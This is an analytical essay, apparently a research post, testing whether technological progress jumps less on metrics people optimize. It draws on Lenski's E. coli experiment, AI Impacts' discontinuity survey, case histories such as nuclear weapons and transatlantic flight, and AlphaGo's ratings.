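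Rohin Shah thought Ngo's first question had an obvious answer, since humans could hardly have evolved without simple changes of that kind. He thought the argument depends much more on what is being selected than on the skill of the selector. Even if developers were as crude as natural selection, he would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. He compared selection to a physics student who needs abstract algebra for a research project and learns it quickly because of earlier practice with physics. The student's ability in algebra would jump, but it would be odd to attribute the jump to an oversight, because the student had been trying to learn physics.

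Shah also found it strange to expect more jumps from less capable researchers, because deep understanding makes large breakthroughs possible, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo replied that researchers can be clever enough to find a powerful idea and still spend years looking in the wrong direction, while the gain they are missing grows. Both can be right, since better understanding makes large discoveries possible and slowness in finding them makes each one larger.

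Shah and Ngo came closest to a direct test when they imagined someone breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that had made the most progress toward a technological civilization. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human evolution, at least if the breeder could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Shah's condition matters because the breeder would have to recognize those early signs. A company can measure whether customers find its AI useful today, but it may not know which of the AI's weak abilities will matter most later. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for usefulness that people can already measure.

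### Twelve populations of bacteria

Human intelligence evolved once, and nobody measured fitness along the way. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that avoids both problems, though with a far simpler organism. He founded twelve populations from the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. The supply of glucose, their food, limits their growth. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to compete against their descendants. The descendants' relative fitness is their growth rate divided by that of their ancestors.

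Fitness is the quantity that selection acts on here, and on average it has followed a smooth curve. Michael Wiser and colleagues showed in 2013 that a power law fits the first 50,000 generations. If *t* is the number of generations, average fitness relative to the ancestor is

fitness = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095.

The power law gives a fitness of 1.46 after 10,000 generations, 1.70 after 50,000 and 1.72 after 60,000. Fitness rises by 46% in the first 10,000 generations and by less than 2% between generations 50,000 and 60,000, but it never reaches a ceiling. A rival formula has a ceiling of about 1.70. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 new competitions to compare the two. Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the power law had predicted 3.9% and the formula with a ceiling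 1.3%.

Some of this smoothness comes from averaging across populations and from infrequent measurement. Wiser's group measured each population at 41 points in 50,000 generations. In slides for a 2017 talk, Lenski contrasted the long-term average with a closer look at a single population, which he and Michael Travisano had described in 1994. Its fitness rose in steps early on, as mutations with large benefits spread.

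Suppose one cell in a million has a mutation that makes it grow 10% faster. Its descendants need about 170 generations to reach a tenth of the population, and average fitness barely changes in that time. They then grow from a tenth to nine tenths in 63 generations, or less than ten days, raising average fitness from 1% to 9% above its old level. So average fitness, the quantity under selection, itself moves abruptly, and the steps are largest early on, when big improvements are still available.

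The long-term fitness curve is also weak evidence about what slows progress. The best mutations may have run out, or each new mutation may have helped less because the bacteria were already fitter. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) tested competing models against 50,000 generations of data. The slowing rise in fitness did little to distinguish models in which mutations affect one another's benefits from models in which they do not.

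The medium also contains a large amount of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. No population gained this ability for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each, according to the 2008 abstract by Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski, reprinted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*. By generation 31,500, one population contained bacteria that could use citrate, and that population later became larger and more diverse. The other eleven still lacked the ability after 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

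The first bacteria to use citrate used it poorly. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, dates this weak ability to just before generation 31,500 and the population's several-fold growth to shortly after generation 33,000. The roughly 1,500 generations in between took more than seven months. An observer who recognized the weak ability would have had some warning of the growth, much as Christiano expects with new technologies.

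The experiment at first seems to fit the claim well, because fitness rose smoothly while an ability that was not being selected for jumped. The increase in population size fits best, because selection favors bacteria that outgrow their neighbors whether or not the total number rises. The larger population was therefore a by-product.

Citrate use is harder to classify. It was beneficial in itself, because it gave the bacteria a large food supply that no competitor could use. Selection for growth in this medium had been intense from the first day, and using citrate was one way to grow. It should therefore count as a jump on an optimized metric, like a new method in a crowded industry. Selection had no working version of citrate use to improve beforehand, but that is true of every invention and doesn't show that the metric was neglected.

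The smooth fitness curve cannot settle whether optimized metrics rise smoothly, because it omits the experiment's most famous jump, the evolution of citrate use. Lenski and Wiser's 2015 test left out the population that uses citrate because the standard competition does not work on it. They also excluded two other populations, and none of the remaining nine had evolved this ability. These exclusions were reasonable for their purpose.

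Intense selection may even have delayed the breakthrough. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the first mutation needed for citrate use into bacteria from different stages of the population's history. The mutation gave a slight benefit even in the original ancestor. But bacteria with it had to compete with others that were improving faster on glucose, and the new ability could take hold only after this competition had eased. Strong pressure to improve can therefore leave a valuable path unexplored if its first step gives a smaller benefit than the alternatives.

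Blount, Borland and Lenski were testing the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould's idea that evolution would turn out differently if we could replay it, according to The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008). They were not asking whether selected traits improve more smoothly than others. They restarted the population from frozen samples and concluded that an earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made citrate use more likely to evolve. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) likewise asks how far outcomes depend on chance events and their order. None of this work counts the abilities that the bacteria could have gained but did not, which a comparison of jump rates would require.

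Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question whether citrate use is as hard to reach as its single appearance suggests. In earlier work with Dustin Van Hofwegen, they had selected for the ability more directly and obtained citrate users within about 100 generations. This was a small-scale version of the breeding program that Ngo and Shah imagined. Under direct selection, the ability appeared tens of thousands of generations sooner, which supports Christiano's view that neglected abilities can have room for easy gains. The result supports smoothness less strongly, since within a few weeks bacteria that could not live on citrate at all gave rise to bacteria that could.

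## A survey of 38 technology trends

Technology offers many more cases than evolution does. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, including building heights and book prices. They hoped to learn how common large jumps are and where they tend to happen, to give people thinking about AI a historical rate to start from.

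### Choosing and judging the trends

AI Impacts gathered examples by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. According to its account of the method, this brought in around ninety suggestions, about fifty of which the group had not finished investigating. For each suggestion it took up, the group looked for recorded measures that the technology might have affected. In its invented example, a tip that fishing hooks became much stronger in 1997 might lead to data on the strength of hooks, their yearly cost, or the number of fish that one hook can catch. Many suggestions went no further because nobody could find data.

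The researchers extrapolated each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly had another shape. They reconsidered the trend at each new data point. Grace then judged which discontinuities were robust.

The survey found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, including 39 of at least a hundred years. These came from 63 events, because one event can move several metrics at once. Only 14 of the 88 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missiles, and YBa2Cu3O7, a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than any known before it.

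Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, about one new data point in 70 was such a jump, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

This was more than the group had expected. Its 2018 page on AGI had described jumps of over ten years as rare on "natural and desirable metrics", and AI Impacts had verified only about five examples by then. Good examples had been hard to find, which Grace took as a sign that few existed. The researchers later came across many jumps in places where they had not particularly been looking.

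### Which kinds of metric jumped

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they concern and by how closely they approximate the purpose of the work. Technical metrics concern basic physical quantities, product metrics concern usable goods and services, and a few others concern whole industries or society at large. In the second sorting, a *feature*, such as the size of a ship, is a desirable characteristic that falls well short of the whole purpose. A *performance proxy*, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day, comes close to the purpose. A *value proxy*, such as the real price of books, approximates what the work is worth after costs.

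| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities of over 10 years | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 1 |

All five discontinuities in the last row come from one trend, the number of books produced in Western Europe. Its data points are 50 or 100 years apart, and Grace thought it unsurprising for such a noisy trend to sometimes be a century ahead of the best guess.

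The contrast between product features and performance proxies looks like good evidence that jumps occur mainly on neglected metrics. Of the 22 trends in these two groups, 11 had a large discontinuity and 11 did not. There are 74,613 ways to pick six trends from the 22, and all six lack a large discontinuity in only 462 of them. If large discontinuities had nothing to do with the kind of metric, the chance of a split this lopsided would therefore be 462 ÷ 74,613, or about 0.6% (a one-sided Fisher's exact test).

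But the test assumes that the 22 trends are independent, and many of them overlap. Going by the individual case studies, of the 11 product features with large jumps, four measure the height of structures, three speed across the Atlantic, two ship size, one bridge span and one altitude. The Pyramid of Djoser alone produced a large jump in three of the height trends. If we count each of these subjects once, five of the ten product features had large jumps, and still none of the six performance proxies did. If both kinds of trend were equally likely to jump, the chance of that split would be about 6%.

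The count of zero jumps among the performance proxies is also less certain than it looks. One of those proxies is cotton ginned per person per day, and two early gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts excluded them because it could easily have been missing records of earlier machines. That was sensible, but the result depends on it. If cotton ginning is counted as one jump among the six performance proxies, and the overlapping features are still merged, the chance rises to about 22%.

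The size and number of discontinuities also depend on the curve used to extrapolate the trend. The Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities in tonnage and six in displacement when the researchers extrapolated in the usual way. They would have had none if the researchers had expected the hyperbolic growth that the data seem to follow, in which growth keeps speeding up toward a date when size would become infinite. The *Great Eastern*'s lead would have shrunk from around 400 years to 11 or 13. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate check, puts the same ship about 40 years ahead in length, but it counts the years until someone built a longer ship, in 1899, rather than years of earlier progress. It also puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit one year ahead of the trend in time needed to travel around the world if each hour saved counts equally, and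 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time does.

Irregular trends may account for part of the pattern. Grace noted that ten of the 38 trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and that all ten had discontinuities. The 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have discontinuities.

### How selection could mislead

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so it treats its overall rate of jumps as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The group picked all its metrics in the same way, but, as Grace pointed out, comparisons between kinds of metric could still be biased if people are better at spotting jumps in some kinds than in others.

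Suppose that 10 out of 100 features have jumped, and 10 out of 100 performance measures. Features such as height and size are easy to look up, so people notice all ten of their jumps but only two of the jumps in performance measures. If researchers then study these 12 cases along with five smooth trends of each kind, they will find jumps in 10 of 15 features (67%) and 2 of 7 performance measures (29%), even though the true rate is 10% for both.

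But the choice of trends also worked against the claim in some cases. The researchers examined cotton ginning because Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 is famous for transforming an industry, and their best estimate was that it put output per person 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend. They examined syphilis treatment because of penicillin. On a brief look at the evidence, penicillin was not much more effective than the drug before it, although it was far less unpleasant to take. People had reason to expect jumps in both of these performance proxies, but neither invention produced a large one.

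The three value proxies had no discontinuities. This would be the most relevant result for AI's usefulness if the data were better. The real price of books in England fell steeply after the printing press arrived, but it seems to have fallen about as steeply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The estimates for the cost-effectiveness of nuclear explosives were very uncertain. Grace warned that these trends were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers were more likely to have missed jumps in them. The sample is also tiny. Even if half of all value proxies had jumps, there would be a one in eight chance of finding none in three chosen at random.

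There is still a theoretical reason to expect value for money to change more smoothly than features. In an example on AI Impacts' page about AGI, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at just over 500 meters per second. Manufacturers who can make only slower guns would accept almost a hundred times the cost to pass that speed. Bullet speed may then jump, but the buyer gets a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly changes. The argument assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold and can reach it by spending more. If somebody finds a cheap way past it, value for money jumps too.

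### Features that people worked hard to improve

Even a perfect comparison between technical features and performance proxies would not settle the claim, because people may be trying to improve a feature too. AI Impacts classifies particle energy as a technical feature, yet physicists build larger accelerators largely to raise it. The highest temperature at which a material superconducts is also classified as a technical feature, and it made its largest jump in 1987, during a rush of research set off by a discovery the year before.

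Relabeling two subjects as optimized would be enough to remove the pattern. Ocean liners competed for decades to make the fastest Atlantic crossing, and engineers want longer bridge spans where they must cross wide water without supports. With these two relabeled, the overlapping trends merged and the two early cotton gins left out, three of eight neglected subjects have a large jump, compared with two of eight optimized ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction half the time.

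I don't think this relabeling is obviously right. To judge it, we would need evidence about what people were spending and aiming for before each jump, which AI Impacts did not collect systematically. The survey therefore left open whether more effort makes jumps rarer.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites the survey as evidence that large jumps are rare in highly optimized domains. It describes the survey as a search for rapid progress on metrics that people were optimizing for. But AI Impacts only excluded metrics that hardly anyone cared about, which is a much weaker condition. The paper argues that heavy effort splits a problem into many parts, and that if every part is necessary, overall progress is still limited by the others after a leap in one. That may well be true, but the survey does not test it.

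### Smooth trends and changes of pace

Several of the smoothest trends come from fields where many people were spending heavily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* singles out one jump in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018, equal to four years of progress, in 2008. The association that rates the programs had just moved some of them to much faster computers, and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at about the same time. This modest jump therefore seems to combine two separate improvements.

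Engineers measure a communication link by its bandwidth-distance product, which is the rate at which it carries information multiplied by the distance covered. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no jump of more than ten years in this product between 1840 and 2015. It also reports none in optical fiber alone from 1975 to 2000, or in the total capacity of Atlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. In January 2023 the group added a note that the page contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks are unlikely to affect the conclusion. Progress in particle accelerators was similarly smooth on all three measures the researchers tried.

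The last of these cases is image recognition. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet made far fewer mistakes than its rivals in ImageNet, an annual contest for labeling pictures. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two earlier years of results.

These cases fit the claim that jumps are rarer on optimized metrics, but they support it less than they seem to, because measuring jumps in years of progress makes fast trends look smooth. Grace reports that the brightness of artificial light rose by about 0.5% a year until the 1940s, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. A light source 65% brighter than any before it would have been a hundred years of progress at the old rate, but only about nine months at the new one. A hundred-year jump at the new rate would have required multiplying the brightness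 by 10²⁸.

Some of the records are also short. AI Impacts found an average of one large robust discontinuity per trend per thousand years. At that rate, a typical trend would have about a 3% chance of one in 34 years, the length of the chess ratings record, so the lack of one there is unsurprising. The lack of any jump of more than ten years' progress is more informative, since smaller jumps were much more common.

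The survey's discontinuities often came with a sharp change in the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. The jump equaled 140 years of progress at the old rate but only about ten at the new one, so it would have seemed much less remarkable to anyone who knew the pace was about to change.

Land speed records show that the pace of progress can change sharply without a large jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. The new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of the average pace across all records. Grace did not separate features from performance proxies when counting changes of pace, so it remains unclear whether effort makes such changes rarer.

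### Broader samples

One way to avoid choosing trends for their jumps is to start from a list made for another purpose. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, did this with 50 technologies that have a history on Wikipedia, including condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines. Sempere judged that 19 had plausibly had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the sample, would be big.

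The survey does not show that jumps are nearly as common as in AI Impacts' collection, where 32% of trends had a large robust one. Sempere relied mainly on encyclopedia articles and personal judgment, did not calculate how far each advance was ahead of its trend, and admitted to knowing little about several of the fields. If a third of the twelve big cases would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate would be 8%. A technology also has many metrics that could jump, so the rate per technology should be higher than the rate per trend.

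Sempere's reasons are more useful here than the totals, because several concern cost or output, which manufacturers have every reason to improve. Aluminum counts as a big discontinuity because new refining processes made it cheap, and the car counts because of the speed of Ford's production. Glass counts as a medium one. Skilled workers made bottles by hand for $1.80 a gross (144 bottles), while an automatic machine introduced in 1905 made them for 10 to 12 cents, a reduction of at least 93%. These are possible counterexamples, but we would need to know how fast costs had been falling beforehand to express any of these jumps in years of earlier progress. Other entries point to a surge in effort, such as radar, which advanced extremely quickly because several countries were developing it during the Second World War.

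Two studies from 2026 use far more data. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) analyzed about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogs. For each capability, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached. They recorded an advance whenever this level improved by more than about 26% between one usable year of data and the next. In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of the 63 episodes of advance (78%) lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the improvement over the three years beginning with an advance came in the first year, compared with a third if progress had been perfectly steady.

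This is evidence that progress can be lumpy in a competitive commercial industry, but not that it involves large discontinuities, because a 26% improvement may equal only a year or two of earlier progress. The method also somewhat favors a lumpy result. Steady improvement of 20% every year would never count as an advance, and a three-year window that must start with an unusually good year will tend to look front-loaded.

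M'Hamdi and Jeong then screened the catalogs more systematically and kept 204 capabilities. They tried to predict advances from each capability's own history, then added 20 indicators, including some that describe competition among manufacturers. The added indicators made the predictions worse in 15 of the 19 years they tested. If competition reliably made progress smoother or rougher, these indicators might have improved the predictions. But M'Hamdi and Jeong estimated each manufacturer's share by counting its products, which is a poor measure of how much anyone was spending to improve a particular capability. Their screening also excluded metrics that had barely changed.

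In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied over 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. The tasks included AI benchmarks, data science competitions, superconducting materials and Formula 1 races, and many of them attracted intense competition. In all nine domains, new records tended to come in bursts separated by long periods without any. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take.

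This doesn't rule out the idea that effort makes progress smooth, because Yin and Wang counted the attempts between records, not the years between them or the size of each improvement. A thousand attempts without a record take ten years at 100 attempts a year, but about five weeks at 10,000 a year. Heavy effort could therefore make progress smooth from year to year even if records always arrive in bursts. Yin and Wang also found that programming contests produced about 2.3 times as many records when competitors could see the leading solutions, so the pace of progress may depend on how much people share as well as how much they spend.

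No published study appears to have sorted a broad sample of trends by how much effort went into improving them before checking which ones jumped. Such a study would need a rule for choosing metrics, records of spending and staffing from before each advance, and data at similar intervals for every trend. It would also need more trends than past surveys have included. If 30% of neglected metrics had large jumps and only 10% of optimized ones did, researchers would need about 60 independent trends of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The AI Impacts survey had 38 trends in total, and many of them overlapped.

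## Jumps on measures that people cared about

The histories of some famous inventions are detailed enough to show how hard people were trying before a jump. The same four questions apply to each:

1. Were people trying to improve this metric before it jumped?
2. How much were they spending on it?
3. Did spending itself rise suddenly?
4. Did a measure that includes cost also jump?

A jump counts against the claim if many people were already spending money to improve the metric. Defenders of the claim can still reply that a sudden rise in spending caused the jump, or that value for money rose smoothly. Either reply is more convincing if someone could have given it before the jump. These cases can't show how common jumps are, because most of them are famous for their jumps.

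### Size and span

The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. A boiler explosion killed six people on the first voyage, and when a rock later tore a hole in the hull, the ship was too big for the usual repair methods.

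Shipowners in the 1850s spent heavily to get ships that could carry more cargo and passengers and travel faster. Size was a means to these ends, and anyone willing to lose money could set a size record by paying for more iron. A defender of the claim could have made this argument before the record-breaking ship was launched. The Paris Gun is a similar case. It put the altitude record 227 years ahead of the previous trend in 1918, but the German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy to do it.

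The George Washington Bridge is harder to judge. When it opened in New York in 1931, its main span of 3,500 feet was nearly twice the previous record of 1,850 feet. Unlike Brunel's ship, it was a success, and by 2016 it carried more motor traffic than any other bridge in the world. Grace is unsure why the span was so long but notes that a crossing there was probably unusually valuable. If so, the record jumped because a city with many cars was willing to spend about $60 million, and the bridge doesn't contradict the claim.

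But the designers also used a new theory of suspension bridges, which let them leave out the usual stiffening trusses and make the deck much thinner. That could have made long spans cheaper, which engineers wanted. Without a record of what each foot of span cost on earlier bridges, we can't tell whether that cost fell suddenly.

### Thresholds that people could see coming

In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic in about 16 hours. They averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner, and AI Impacts estimates that this speed was 351 years ahead of the trend for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic.

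Airplanes got faster gradually, but their speed could not count as an Atlantic record until they had a range of about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first airplane, in 1903, could fly only a few hundred feet, at about 30 miles per hour. That was roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so even if the airplane had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time airplanes had enough range, they had been getting faster for 16 years, and all of that progress appeared in the record at once.

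Anyone following the range of airplanes could have predicted the jump. The distance record rose from 24 miles in 1905 to 628 miles in 1912, doubling about every 18 months. At that rate, it would reach 1,600 miles in 1914. In 1913 the *Daily Mail* offered a prize for crossing the Atlantic, and the manufacturer Glenn Curtiss built a flying boat for an attempt in the summer of 1914, but the First World War prevented it.

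The jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic still counts against the claim that jumps occur mainly on measures nobody was optimizing. Shipping lines had competed for the fastest crossing for about eighty years, and the British government had lent the Cunard line £2.6 million to build two very fast liners. Many people were therefore working on the problem, if the field includes everyone trying to improve the metric by any method. The war had also greatly increased spending on aircraft, though not to cross the Atlantic. The cost of carrying a passenger did not jump, since the airplane carried only its two-man crew, and regular passenger flights across the ocean began only in 1939.

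The first intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1957, had to produce a jump if it was to cross the ocean at all. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle has an average horizontal speed of

speed = √(*gR*/2),

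where *R* is the distance covered and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. For 1,600 miles, the answer is about 3,550 meters per second, or 6,900 knots. The previous record on AI Impacts' list, from 1945, was 288 knots. A missile with half the necessary speed would cover only a quarter of the distance and fall into the sea, so there could be no slow early version that crossed the ocean.

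This jump was also foreseeable from the trend. The German V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles, for which the formula gives a speed of roughly 2,400 knots. Rockets were already much faster than airplanes, so a jump was certain if their range kept growing and airplanes did not catch up first. AI Impacts measured the jump at about 500 years. The shortest time in which a weapon could travel between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

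Both superpowers had been spending enormous sums on faster bombers, so they were clearly optimizing for speed. Their spending on long-range rockets also rose steeply in the 1950s, which helps explain when the jump happened but not how large it was. AI Impacts did not measure whether missiles delivered more destruction for the money.

The Atlantic telegraph partly fits the same pattern. Telegraphs were already in use on land, and a cable had linked England and France since 1851, but an Atlantic cable could carry no messages until it spanned the whole ocean. The first complete one, in 1858, put the delivery of a 140-character message about 2,085 years ahead of trend. It worked for about a month. One 98-word message took 16 hours, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

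People were paying for faster messages across the Atlantic before the first telegraph cable was laid. From 1840, the British government paid Cunard £55,000 a year, and later more, to carry mail across the Atlantic by steamship. Spending did jump when the company behind the first cable raised about £350,000, but the mail contracts show that people already cared about message speed. It counts as a neglected metric only if we exclude everyone who was not working on ocean cables.

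The second cable began working in 1866, after a delay that Grace attributes mainly to a lack of support. It carried about eight words a minute, some 80 times as many as the first, and AI Impacts counts it as another jump of 1,335 years. A message of up to 20 words initially cost £20, 400 times the shilling charged for a letter, so the cable didn't make most people's letters cheaper to send. But merchants with urgent news previously couldn't buy delivery within minutes at any price, so value for money may well have jumped for that kind of message.

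Effort on the established technology did not make the record smooth in any of the three cases, and a person who plotted only the record would have been wrong by centuries. Christiano could fairly say that all three jumps resemble his example of a newcomer improving faster than an established technology, which anyone who plots both curves can see coming. To do so, however, forecasters had to follow a different metric, such as the range of airplanes, and know what level it had to reach.

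### Nuclear weapons

Over about a thousand years, the energy in a given weight of explosive rose from around half that of TNT to twice as much as TNT. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump about 7,000 years ahead of trend, or more than 3,000 years ahead with other ways of drawing the trend. It attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than directly to the chain reaction.

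Armies cared about this metric, because a bomber can lift only so much, and they had paid chemists to find stronger explosives. But they cared more about how much destruction they could get for their money, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement there. Its estimates, mostly in 2014 dollars, are very approximate:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
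| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more nuclear bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average nuclear bomb by 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Weapons the United States was planning in 2013 | $400 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to nuclear weapons, since the figures for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb and the airplanes. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guessed that progress becomes more continuous as measures come closer to what people care about, which is an early version of the claim. But she added that nuclear weapons might be an exception, because they let one airplane do the work of many, and airplanes and their crews appeared to cost much more than the bombs.

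A rough calculation suggests that the first atomic bombs still cost more than conventional bombing for the same damage. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of conventional bombs to do the same damage to Hiroshima. At the price of TNT, the explosives would have cost about $22 million in 2014 dollars. A B-29 cost roughly $8.6 million, also in 2014 dollars, so if each could fly 50 missions, the raid would have used up another $38 million worth of aircraft. The total would have been about $60 million, plus fuel and crews, compared with about $335 million for one more atomic bomb.

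By 1954, nuclear weapons may have provided far more explosive energy per dollar than TNT. That year the United States tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 15 megatons, 750 times that of the 1946 bombs. Even if it cost ten times as much to make, it would have provided 75 times as much energy per dollar as those bombs, and nearly 50 times as much as TNT. Damage rises more slowly than energy, but this would still be a very rapid improvement in something governments were paying for.

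Spending certainly jumped, as the project that built the first bombs cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars. A defender can say that a sudden advance is unsurprising when it is this expensive. In a simple model Grace described, people start projects as soon as they become worth the cost, so a new technology can be suddenly much better only if it is also very expensive.

However, the history doesn't fit this model. As Grace pointed out, even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons impossible a few years before they existed, so nobody was putting off building them until the price fell. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* adds that the United States began trying to build them practically as soon as it realized they were feasible, and concludes that they were probably already worth building when people discovered the possibility. If so, the first bombs cost about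 as much as TNT by coincidence rather than because of competition, and different physics could have made them far cheaper.

Someone in 1935 who believed the claim would have predicted no sudden jump in explosive energy per dollar. That prediction would have been right for 1945, though largely by luck. The size of the jump in energy per weight was easier to foresee. Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had estimated in 1903 that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, but nobody then knew how to release that energy on demand.

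Christiano called the atomic bomb the outer limit of what he finds plausible for AI. He thought that with a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars, it would have been a significant but not absurdly large improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar. Yudkowsky replied that even nuclear weapons surely look like business as usual on some graph, especially one of destruction against the whole industry's spending. His complaint is reasonable if the graph is chosen afterward, but governments obviously cared about cost long before 1945.

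### The Wright brothers and Bitcoin

Yudkowsky uses his other examples to argue that inventions often go from not working to working with no half-working version in between. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of his argument, the Wright brothers built the first airplane that could fly at all, not one with four times the wingspan of the last failure. Yudkowsky credits their focus on stability and their wind tunnel. Sempere, in a table posted in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, also rates their work as a plausible big discontinuity, on the grounds that they were more analytical and capable than anyone before them.

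Many enthusiasts wanted to fly, but little money was available. The best-funded was Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department. His airplane crashed into a river nine days before the Wrights succeeded. The Wrights spent about $1,000, so a sudden rise in spending can't explain their success, and Christiano's account of large budgets entering small fields doesn't apply.

But it is hard to find a useful metric that jumped. The Wrights' longest flight on the first day covered 852 feet, while the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had glided about 820 feet in the 1890s. Controlled flight with an engine and a pilot was new, but first appearances don't count as discontinuities. By late 1905 the Wrights could fly 24 miles, so the distance record was rising very fast, but trains were still a cheaper way to travel. People at the time could have made Christiano's point that the airplane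 was not worth much at first, and the following decades support it.

Yudkowsky pointed out that Bitcoin had no close precursor among cryptocurrencies, but an earlier digital currency, the gold-backed e-gold, was handling about $2 billion a year in transactions by 2006, much more than Bitcoin did in its first two years. US prosecutors charged e-gold's operators in 2007. Yudkowsky mentioned e-gold to argue that making a slightly better version was pointless because governments would shut it down. Bitcoin could survive where better-run companies could not because it had no central operator to prosecute.

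Bitcoin crossed a real threshold, but it did not become valuable overnight. It launched in January 2009, and its coins were worth $1 billion in total by 2013 and $1 trillion in 2021. Before the launch, only a few enthusiasts with very little funding had been trying to build money without a central issuer. So even if the launch counts as a jump, it happened in a neglected field.

### AlphaGo

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. DeepMind rated its programs and their rivals on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

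| Program | Date | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program | Before AlphaGo | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 |

Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before AlphaGo. At that rate, the first version of AlphaGo was about six years ahead of Crazy Stone, and AlphaGo Zero was about 16 years ahead.

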